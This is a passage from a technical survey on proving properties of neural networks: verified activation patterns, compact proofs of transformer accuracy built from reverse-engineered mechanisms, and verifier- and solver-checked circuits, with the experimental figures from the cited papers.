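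One way to find a pattern is a greedy search like the one for pixels. It records which neurons are on for one input, then frees whole layers, starting from the last. Once freeing a whole layer breaks the proof, it moves on to single neurons. The other way, which needs fewer verifier queries, trains a decision tree to predict the output from the on/off states in one layer, then uses the verifier to try to prove the tree's rules.

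The researchers applied the second method to an ACAS Xu network, which advises drones on avoiding collisions. A pattern in the fifth of its six hidden layers, for the advice "clear of conflict", matched 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs, or 28%. The proof succeeded only after they tightened the pattern, so the proven version may match fewer inputs. To use the pattern in a larger proof, they had to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

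Patterns that also fix the neurons in earlier layers cover far fewer inputs. The 3,600 that the researchers proved together covered only 5,532 of the inputs.

The patterns did make other proofs faster. To show that the network gives the right advice throughout a region, the researchers proved that every input in the region produces the pattern and that the pattern implies the advice. For one property, the two steps together took 7 minutes, while a direct proof took 31.

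### How much the proved patterns cover

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) built patterns across all the layers of a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons. For each digit, the pattern includes the neurons that have the same state for at least a chosen share of the digit's training images. With a share of 99%, a verifier proved that every possible input with the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) have this pattern.

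When all the training images had to agree, fewer neurons qualified, and the looser pattern matched 99% of the test images. But the proof failed, and even for inputs within 0.2 of one particular image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits.

The 84% is still a large improvement on ordinary robustness proofs, which cover a small box around each training image. Any two images of the same digit differ in some pixel by more than 0.05, the largest change allowed in the 2021 verification competition, so boxes of that size contain none of the test images. For CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the researchers proved patterns only within boxes around particular images, and only against one wrong class.

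Covering a share of test images is also different from covering the same share of the input space, since almost all possible arrays of pixels look like noise. Coverage of the input space is easier to measure for ACAS Xu, which has only a few inputs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked at head-on encounters for which the advice is "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of that region. An activation pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and removing unnecessary neurons from the pattern raised its coverage to 32%.

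To find the unnecessary neurons, they reran the greedy search, this time freeing one neuron at a time. For the digit 0, this took 751 queries and cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480, while the share of matching test images rose from 72% to 99%. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons, needed only 33 queries and ended with 532 neurons and a share of 93%.

If a query took more than five minutes, the search kept the neuron being tested, so the final pattern may still contain neurons it doesn't need. The method also accepts patterns that are proved only inside a box around a reference image. A match with 99% of the test images may therefore be a weaker result than the 84% from 2022, which came with a proof for the whole input space.

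The newer tool in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) has a similar problem. It learns rules with numerical thresholds as well as on/off states, and tries to prove each rule inside a box around the training inputs that satisfy it. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the region, first to the activations of one training input and finally to that input itself. The proof for a single input always succeeds, but it shows only what running the network once on that input would show.

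One of its rules, for the digit 5, matched 78% of the test images of that digit, and the tool proved it in 15 seconds without narrowing the region. But the rule is about the last layer, which has one neuron per digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to exceed about 2,203 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,203, which already rules out those digits, so only the comparison with 9 needs further proof. The rule therefore explains little about how the network recognizes a 5.

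The patterns found so far for larger models have no proofs. The same tool extracted a rule for when CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, classifies cars and trucks correctly. The rule held without exception on the training images, but CLIP correctly classified only 67% of the test images that satisfied it. Geng, Wang and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier. These patterns excluded every adversarial example the researchers tried, but the network was too large for a verifier to check.

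### What the explanations leave out

A sufficient reason depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same sufficient reasons, even if they work differently inside. The network that computes x₂ as ReLU(3x₂) − ReLU(2x₂) has the same minimal explanations as one that uses x₂ directly. Only an imprecise verifier would distinguish the two, because of its own approximation error.

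Sufficient reasons can still be useful, especially when each input has a clear meaning. A reason stated in such inputs is much easier to learn from than a list of 204 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues took an ACAS Xu input that satisfied one of their patterns and looked for the features that had to stay fixed for the pattern to hold. When the distance and the two angles between the aircraft were fixed at certain values, neither aircraft's speed made any difference. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and previously unknown.

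Activation patterns depend on how the network works internally, so they can differ between networks that compute the same function. Proving that a pattern guarantees an output also establishes more than a correlation between some neurons and that output, because the proof covers inputs that nobody has tested. But a list of 480 neurons with their on/off states doesn't explain what any of them detects, and Geng and colleagues leave that question to future work. The patterns also omit how strongly each neuron fires.

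Proving a pattern also doesn't establish what its neurons cause. The proof covers only inputs that produce the pattern naturally, and patching the same neurons could create a combination of activations that no input produces. The pattern is only sufficient, so the network may reach the same answer in other ways. For instance, the toy network assigns the input (1, 0) to class 1 even though it doesn't produce the pattern "a on, b off".

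To explain a mechanism, a researcher would also have to show how the network computes the pattern from the input and why the pattern leads to the output. A verifier can prove that the pattern leads to the output without giving a reason that a person could follow. Circuits come somewhat closer to explaining a mechanism because they keep the connections between components. Hadad and colleagues use the same greedy search to find small circuits.

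## Accuracy bounds proved from a reverse-engineered algorithm

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the whole mechanism by which small transformers pick the largest of four numbers, then used it to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove things about it with far less computation than running it on every input. If so, researchers can use the length of a proof to measure how well they understand a network.

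### The theorem and its two parts

All the theorems have the same form:

s̄ ≥ b, where s̄ is the model's average score over all inputs

The score can be any computable function of the model's output and the correct answer. Gross and colleagues scored correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0, and weighted all possible inputs equally, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

The proof consists of a program, C, and an argument, Q. C takes a model's weights and returns a number, and Q shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers have to find Q only once, and a computer can then run C on any model with the same architecture and task. Abstract interpretation divides the work similarly, with one soundness proof for each transfer function.

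Two programs meet this standard without any understanding of the model. One always returns 0, which is quick but vacuous. The other runs the model on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which is slow. Gross and colleagues place other proofs between these extremes using two measures:

- Length is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions and multiplications, that C performs.
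- Tightness is b/s̄, the share of the true accuracy that the proof establishes.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats proof length as a measure of an explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the bound as a measure of its accuracy. Length reflects only the work of checking a proof, not the work of finding one, which can be much greater.

C has to ignore some details of the model to be shorter than brute force. A proof has to replace these details with the values that would hurt the model's accuracy most, rather than with zero or an average, as in patching. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". If the model would answer correctly with those values, it also does so with the real ones. C finds the worst values for large groups of inputs at once, because finding them separately for each input would save no computation.

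### How this differs from a robustness proof

Gross and colleagues bound the share of all possible inputs that the model gets right, whereas an ordinary robustness proof covers only a small region around one input. Their bound requires a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for recognizing a cat in a photograph.

An accuracy bound is also weaker than a robustness proof because, if b is 0.95, the model may still fail on 5% of inputs, and an adversary could use only those. C records the groups of inputs on which it has proved the model correct, so the researchers can recompute the bound for another distribution by reweighting the groups. The new bound will be low if most of the weight falls on groups where C could not prove the model correct.

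### How the model finds the largest number

The inputs are sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The model is a transformer with one attention head, no MLP (the block of ordinary neurons that usually follows attention) and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 0.9992.

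The model gives its answer at the last position, so the last number supplies the query that the attention head compares with each key. The logits are the sum of the head's output and a direct path from the last number to the output. By multiplying the weight matrices together, the researchers could summarize most of the model in three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The score table gives the attention score of each number for each possible last number.
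- The copying table gives the effect on each logit of attending to a number.
- The direct table gives the effect of the last number on each logit through the direct path.

Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

The attention scores hardly depend on the last number, but they rise steadily with the number being scored. Increasing that number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its score on average, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. On the input 50, 12, 30, 7, practically all the attention goes to 50.

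The model attends to the largest number and copies it, because attending to a number raises that number's logit the most. This does not hold for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. The direct path and position have little effect. When the researchers removed position's influence on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

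### Proofs of decreasing length

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs (140 trillion).

The cubic proof checks only what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To see why these are enough, take a wrong answer j. Let r(t) be the amount by which attending to the number t favors j over the right answer, and r₀ the same amount for the direct path. Leaving position aside, the model prefers the right answer to j whenever

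exp(s₁)·(r(t₁) + r₀) + … + exp(s₄)·(r(t₄) + r₀) < 0

where sᵢ is the attention score of the number tᵢ. Each number contributes its own term, and once the last number is fixed, that term does not depend on the other numbers. In the sequence 50, 12, 30, 7, replacing both 12 and 30 with whichever of them has the larger term cannot lower the sum. If the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 7 and on 50, 30, 30, 7, it must therefore be right on 50, 12, 30, 7 as well.

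That leaves fewer than 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. For each one, C checks each possible count of copies and uses the least favorable order, looking up most values in the precomputed tables. The proof takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 0.9531.

This proof uses the fact that the model splits into separate paths, and it gives a good bound because position matters so little. Unlike this proof, the sub-cubic proofs use the fact that larger numbers get more attention, so they don't have to check every possible third number.

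In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attention to the largest number usually favors the right answer by at least 7, while attention to another number can favor a wrong answer by about 43. The number just below the largest gets about 0.3 times as much attention as the largest, so its effect can reach about 13 (43 × 0.3), enough to outweigh the 7. A number three below the largest has an effect of only about 1.1. C can therefore assume the worst about how such numbers affect the logits and still prove the answer correct.

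For each pair of largest and last numbers, the proof uses a gap g. C treats all other numbers at least g below the largest as one group, and counts a sequence as wrong if any of its smaller numbers is less than g below the largest. For example, suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7 and the gap is 5. The 50 can be in any of three positions, and the other two numbers can be anything from 0 to 45, so a single check covers more than 6,000 sequences. The group plays the same role as a description in an abstract domain.

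The obvious way to find the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. But the search does not add to the length of a proof that uses these gaps, because that proof only has to list them and check that they work.

The sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹ FLOPs (2 million) and guarantees an accuracy of 0.702. The table gives average results for the 151 models. (The last column counts what the proof leaves unexplained.)

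| Proof | Accuracy bound | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without "mean+diff" | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank approximation of the score table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Score table bounded without multiplying out its factors | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The same strategies worked on longer sequences. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, far more than it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. For 5 and 10 numbers, the guarantees were 94.1% and 91.4%.

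One gap in these proofs is that Q treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas the computer rounds when it runs C. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors to future work and expect existing methods to handle them.

### The "mean+diff" trick

Half of the sub-cubic bound comes from a simple trick. C often needs the smallest possible value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take cubic time. Suppose each variable has two possible values:

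| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y), for the two values of x | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| g(y, z), for the two values of z | −9 or −8 | 1 or 2 |

The true minimum of f + g is 1, reached both at y = 1 (10 − 9) and at y = 2 (0 + 1). If C minimizes f and g separately, it gets 0 − 9 = −9. This bound is sound but far too low, because C used y = 2 in f and y = 1 in g. Interval arithmetic makes the same kind of error on x·x when it lets the two factors take different values.

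We first replace f with its average over x, which is 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. We then add that average to g and minimize, which gives 1.5. Since f never falls more than 0.5 below its average, the original sum is at least 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is its true minimum. Each step involves only two variables at a time.

The result is sound for any f and g, but it is tight only if f varies little with x, so we use the interpretation to identify quantities that hardly vary. For instance, the direct path has about the same effect whatever the last number is. Adding the trick raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of compute.

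### Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

Gross and colleagues also measured understanding more directly, using a proof's unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behavior, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof treats the model as a black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 logits for each, so its unexplained dimensionality is 2³⁰. For the cubic proof it is about 2¹⁴, roughly the number of entries in the precomputed tables.

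Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, as the researchers had expected. But the model has only 8,300 weights (about 2¹³), so most of the drop in unexplained dimensions comes from replacing a giant list of inputs and outputs with a description about the size of the model itself. Few of the proofs compress the description further than the weights already do.

The researchers did not understand the parts they could not shorten. They knew that the copying table favors the number the model attends to, but not how the weights produce that pattern, so every proof had to multiply out the whole table.

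Gross and colleagues then tested whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some of their proofs assume that the score table has rank one, meaning that its entry for a last number q and another number t is a product u(q)·v(t). A singular value decomposition splits the table into pieces of this form and measures the size of each. The largest piece was on average about 620 times the size of the second largest, and a higher ratio means that the table is closer to rank one. Among models bounded with the same kind of proof, those with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. For the proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness, and an increase of 100 in the ratio went with a gain in tightness of about 2 percentage points.

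Across all the proofs, however, those that use more of the interpretation tend to have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of an imperfectly regular model loses more detail. A bound of 0.70 therefore indicates a worse interpretation than a bound of 0.95 only if the two proofs have similar lengths.

### When small errors become a vacuous bound

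The score table is the product of four matrices, two for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers) and two for queries and keys. A proof can avoid multiplying them out by approximating each matrix with one or two rank-one pieces and bounding the effect of the remainder. The four remainders look like noise, and their product is small. The largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product averaged about 2. Moving from one number to the next changes the unscaled score by about 7, so an error of about 2 has little effect.

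A proof that bounds each leftover separately gets a much larger figure. It can measure each matrix's size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is quick to compute. The norms of the four leftovers were about 9.9, 4.4, 4.4 and 9.9. Their product is about 1,900, and allowing for the difference between two entries raises the bound to about 2,670. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error of 2,670 could reverse the order of any two scores, and the accuracy bound becomes vacuous.

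Better methods gave tighter bounds. Multiplying the largest singular values of the leftover matrices gave a bound of about 47, but this takes more computation. Another method adds up the differences within the rows of each matrix, which takes only about one operation per weight. It gave a bound of 97 for the model studied most closely. Proofs that used such methods still guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.316.

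All these bounds allow for the worst possible alignment between the leftovers. Ruling that out would require either multiplying the matrices or finding a reason why the errors don't line up, and there may be no such reason. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers with random numbers of the same kind, the largest difference was about 1.3, compared with just under 1.85 in the actual model. The leftovers therefore contain a little structure, but not enough to make the error a problem. The researchers suggest that heuristic estimates of the typical case might eventually replace worst-case bounds here.

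### Choosing between rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to compare explanations that other researchers had published. They trained 100 networks, each with a single hidden layer, to combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to work out the result of performing one after the other.

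According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to every permutation in a family, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Wu and colleagues confirmed this. But the explanation does not specify how strongly a neuron responds to each family, or exactly how the neuron affects the output. When Wu and colleagues assumed the worst about these details in their proof, the accuracy bound was 0% for every network.

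In the simplest case of their own explanation, a network represents the five objects as five points in four dimensions, all equally far apart, so each permutation moves the points onto one another. The network uses 25 neurons, each handling one ordered pair of points. Changing the input permutations only reorders the terms of the sum over all pairs. An idealized network that follows this pattern exactly therefore has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough to find it.

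The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized network's. Wherever the margin is larger than this error, the real network is also right, by the same argument as for a difference network. Q guarantees that the bound is valid whatever explanation the program receives, so a wrong explanation can only make it looser.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its speed advantage should grow with the number of permutations. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave no guarantee for roughly half of them.

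Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit their explanation. In some, certain pairs of points had no neuron. In others, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group differed between neurons. Wu and colleagues therefore learned from the failed proofs that their understanding had a gap, whereas Gross and colleagues report that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

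A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it, because the proof may have assumed something worse than the explanation requires. They also took a network that the earlier explanation could not fit and repeated the interventions other researchers had used to support that explanation. The results again pointed toward it, so the interventions would not have exposed the mistake.

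### Bounding the work of an MLP

The model that picks the largest number has no MLP, although most transformers do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. These transformers represent numbers as sines and cosines, like the modular-addition model that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had found the relation between them only by trying every input.

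The MLP has to turn waves at one frequency into waves at twice that frequency. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Here k is a frequency and c is a candidate answer. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ and contributes a rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve there, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. The sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve.

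This makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without trying any inputs. With the linear part of ReLU separated out, the slope of the remaining curve is at most 2, so a rectangle's top differs from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the neuron's φ. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c.

For the four main frequencies in one model, the proof bounded the error at 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true error was only 3% to 5%. A naive bound gives 85%, so the explanation tightened the bound but left it far above the true error. The researchers believe that much of this gap comes from cancellation. If the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap nearby, the two errors partly cancel, but nobody knows how to calculate this efficiently.

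Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, 100 of which had the structure needed for the calculation. Those 100 models had 358 main frequencies in total. For 295 of these frequencies, the true errors were below 10%, and the median bound was 40%. Unlike the other two papers, this one bounds the error of a single component, not the accuracy of the whole model.

### Trying the method on a language model

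*Evaluating Explanations* also lists a 2025 paper by Jaburi and others among the uses of compact proofs. In all the work described so far, people had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof automatically for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

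The explanation comes from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The claim is narrower than those in the earlier papers because it concerns the model's loss on a dataset instead of on every possible input. A successful proof would establish the claim with less computation than running the model on that dataset, but it would not cover any other text.

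The bound for the whole model is vacuous, as the researchers expected, because a list of features does not describe how the features combine. Within a single MLP layer, they got non-vacuous bounds by treating each neuron as if it responded only to the feature with the greatest effect on it. For example, if three features contribute 3, 0.5 and 0.4 to a neuron's input, keeping only the first changes the input by 0.9. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the neuron's output changes by at most 0.9.

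In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, so the error is large. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. Unlike certified training, this method leaves the language model unchanged.

They also tested how much the model relies on the strongest features by keeping only the strongest one for each neuron in one layer. An ordinary crosscoder then retained 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. These figures are averages over sampled text, so they don't prove anything, but they suggest that the penalized features would be easier to use in a proof. A bound for the whole model would also need a formula for the errors from layer normalization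 and a complete treatment of attention, for which the researchers have only a first decomposition.

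## Circuits checked by verifiers and solvers

A circuit is made of a network's own components and connections, so a proof about it can bear more directly on the mechanism than a proof about pixels or active neurons. Hadad and colleagues search small image classifiers for circuits that provably stay close to the model throughout a region. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilds part of a GPT-2-sized language model to make exact checking possible, then checks a circuit in it.

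### Varying the input or the patch

A circuit's output depends both on the input and on the values patched in for the components outside it. Hadad and colleagues define one guarantee for each. Let f(x) be the model's output, and C(x, a) the circuit's output on x when the components outside it take the values a:

input-robust: ‖C(z, a) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z, with a fixed

patching-robust: ‖C(x, a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every a that some input in Z produces, with x fixed

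For the first guarantee, the verifier uses a difference network in which zeros replace the circuit's missing components. For the second, it uses two linked copies of the model. One copy runs on an input z that ranges over Z and passes the activations of the components outside the circuit to the other copy, which runs on the fixed input x and computes only the circuit's components. The verifier then bounds how far the output of the copy running on x can move from the constant f(x). A version with three copies checks both guarantees together.

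The greedy search for a sufficient reason also works for circuits, with components in place of input features. It goes from the last layer to the first and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining components still meet the condition. An ordinary circuit search works the same way but tests the condition only on sample inputs.

Hadad and colleagues compared the two searches on four networks, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, in the others. For each circuit, Z consisted of small boxes around three test images, with changes of at most 0.015 in any pixel value. The ordinary search tested only the three images themselves. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network:

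| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout Z | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on the ground) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

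All the verified circuits hold throughout the region, because the search never removes a component without a proof. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. Three images are a weak test, so an ordinary search with more images, or with adversarial examples, would probably produce circuits that hold more often, though it still could not guarantee that any of them do.

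These networks are very small. The digit classifier has about 10,500 parameters, and even its circuits stop being selective once the region grows. When each pixel could change by up to 0.005, the verified circuits for digits averaged 14.5 of the 34 neurons. With changes of up to 0.05, they averaged 28.8, and none of the sampled circuits held.

For the three classifiers, the main experiments bound only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 or 5, which does not guarantee that the circuit and the model give the same answer. If the model's logits are 6 for the right digit and 3 for the next, a circuit with logits of 4.5 and 8 for the same two digits meets a tolerance of 2 but picks the wrong digit. In a further test on digits, the right class had to keep at least half of its original margin over the runner-up. Verified circuits then needed 12.0 neurons on average, compared with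 5.2 for sampled circuits, 73% of which kept that margin.

### What patching robustness tests

For the second guarantee, the comparison circuits were found by setting the missing components to zero or to their average. Between 33% and 63% of these circuits also worked for every patch value in the region. These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the comparison circuits for CIFAR-10.

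The verified circuits for digits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for the circuits found with zeros. This makes sense because the patch values come from inputs very close to the original image, so they usually resemble the activations they replace more than a zero does. With a smaller patching region, the verified circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons.

The guarantee therefore also differs from what most researchers want from patching. Swapping activations between the sentences about France and Italy, for example, tests whether certain components carry information about the country. Patching in values from nearly the same image shows only that small variations in the missing components do little harm. For CIFAR-10, with a tighter tolerance of 0.1, even this modest guarantee required 65.6 of the 72 filters and about an hour and a half per circuit.

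### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The output is the exclusive or of all six components. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network computes x₂. Suppose that a faithful circuit has to match it exactly on all four inputs:

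| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

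The full network is only quasi-minimal because v₆ has no effect on the output. Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, …, v₅} as their example of this, but removing any one of its components changes the output on some input, so that circuit is also locally minimal. No single component can be removed from {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

Here the greedy search removes only v₆ and keeps the other five components, whatever order it uses, although v₁ alone would be enough. The resulting circuit is exactly faithful to the network, but four of its five components are unnecessary. Someone who used the circuit to explain how the network computes x₂ would conclude that x₁ plays a part.

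### When a larger circuit is never worse

The search got stuck because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to {v₁}. If this can never happen, the faithfulness condition is monotonic. One greedy pass then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit because, as with sufficient reasons, a component that could not be removed earlier still cannot be removed at the end.

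Conditions with fixed patch values are often not monotonic. For example, if a network computes x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1] and terms left out of the circuit are set to zero, keeping only x gives exactly the right output. Adding the first ReLU term back gives 2x, which is wrong by up to 1.

Now suppose that each missing term may take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the tolerance must cover the worst case. The circuit that keeps only x can already be off by 1, because the first ReLU might be 1 while the second is 0. Adding a term back can no longer increase the worst error, because it replaces a range of possible values with the term's true value, which was already in that range.

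Hadad and colleagues prove that this works in general if a circuit has to be input-robust and patching-robust together, and two other conditions hold. First, the patching region must contain the input region. Second, if one group of components takes certain values on one input from the patching region, and another group takes certain values on another, some single input in that region must produce both sets of values. The example fails the second condition if the patch values come from one real input, because the two ReLUs are then always equal. They cancel, so the circuit that keeps only x is exact again, but adding one ReLU back makes it fail.

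Networks with several layers can hardly meet the second condition, because the first layer's activations determine the next layer's. In such networks, the greedy search still finds a circuit with a sound error bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that the circuit is subset-minimal.

With a monotonic condition, researchers can also work out how small a faithful circuit could be. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If {a}, {b, c} and {b, d} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit contains a, plus either b or both c and d. The smallest set that meets these requirements is {a, b}, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components. If the verifier proves that {a, b} is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

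For the digit classifier, Hadad and colleagues tested all groups of up to three components, which took thousands of verifier queries per image. None of the greedy circuits was smaller than the resulting lower bound, and some matched it. One run returned an empty circuit because the condition held even with every component patched. This circuit was correct but, like an empty sufficient reason, explained nothing, and the researchers excluded it.

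### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation such searches need in the worst case. The problem is to decide whether a network of ordinary neurons contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output when the other neurons are absent.

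For a single input, this problem is NP-complete, like verifying a ReLU network. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, but there may be exponentially many circuits to try. For all possible inputs, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking one circuit then requires ruling out every input on which it could differ from the model. Researchers can translate the single-input problem into a form that existing logic solvers accept, but they can't do this efficiently for the all-inputs problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

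Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find for a single input. A binary search lists the neurons in some order and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, it tries removing more neurons; otherwise, it tries removing fewer. It stops when removing the first k neurons preserves the output but also removing neuron k + 1 changes it, which makes neuron k + 1 a breaking point. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The remaining circuit can still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that it does not need. When Hadad and colleagues tried binary search with a verifier, it finished first but left larger circuits than the greedy search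 did.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the usual greedy methods are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would explain why published circuits often look convincing on a dataset yet contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs. Their theorems concern the worst case, so trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

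The distance between a discovered circuit and the correct one is hard to measure. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. They test their method on transformers trained to follow a circuit chosen in advance.

### Four properties for a solver to prove

Somani also uses purpose-built models, but to prove things about them. In the main task, the model is given text with an opening quote mark and has to choose a single or double mark to close it. In a second task, it has to choose a square or curly closing bracket. Somani compares only the logits of the two candidates, so the circuit may rank some third token above both.

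The checker is a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold. It receives a description of the circuit together with the negation of the claim. If no values satisfy both, the claim is true, and if some do, they form a counterexample. When the circuit consists of linear pieces, the solver needs no approximation and gives no false alarms. Somani states four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

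| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | On every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice |
| Edge necessity | For every edge, deleting it changes the circuit's choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | The choice survives any change of up to ε in each entry of the final residual vector |

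The residual vector is a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In a model without a final normalization step, the logit of each candidate t is an affine function of the final residual vector r:

logit of t = uₜ·r + bₜ

Suppose that the circuit prefers y to t with margin m. Adding a perturbation η to r changes the margin by (u_y − uₜ)·η. If no entry of η is larger than ε in absolute value, the margin can fall by at most ε‖u_y − uₜ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Some η reaches this limit, by moving every entry by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The choice therefore survives all such perturbations exactly when

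ε < m/‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

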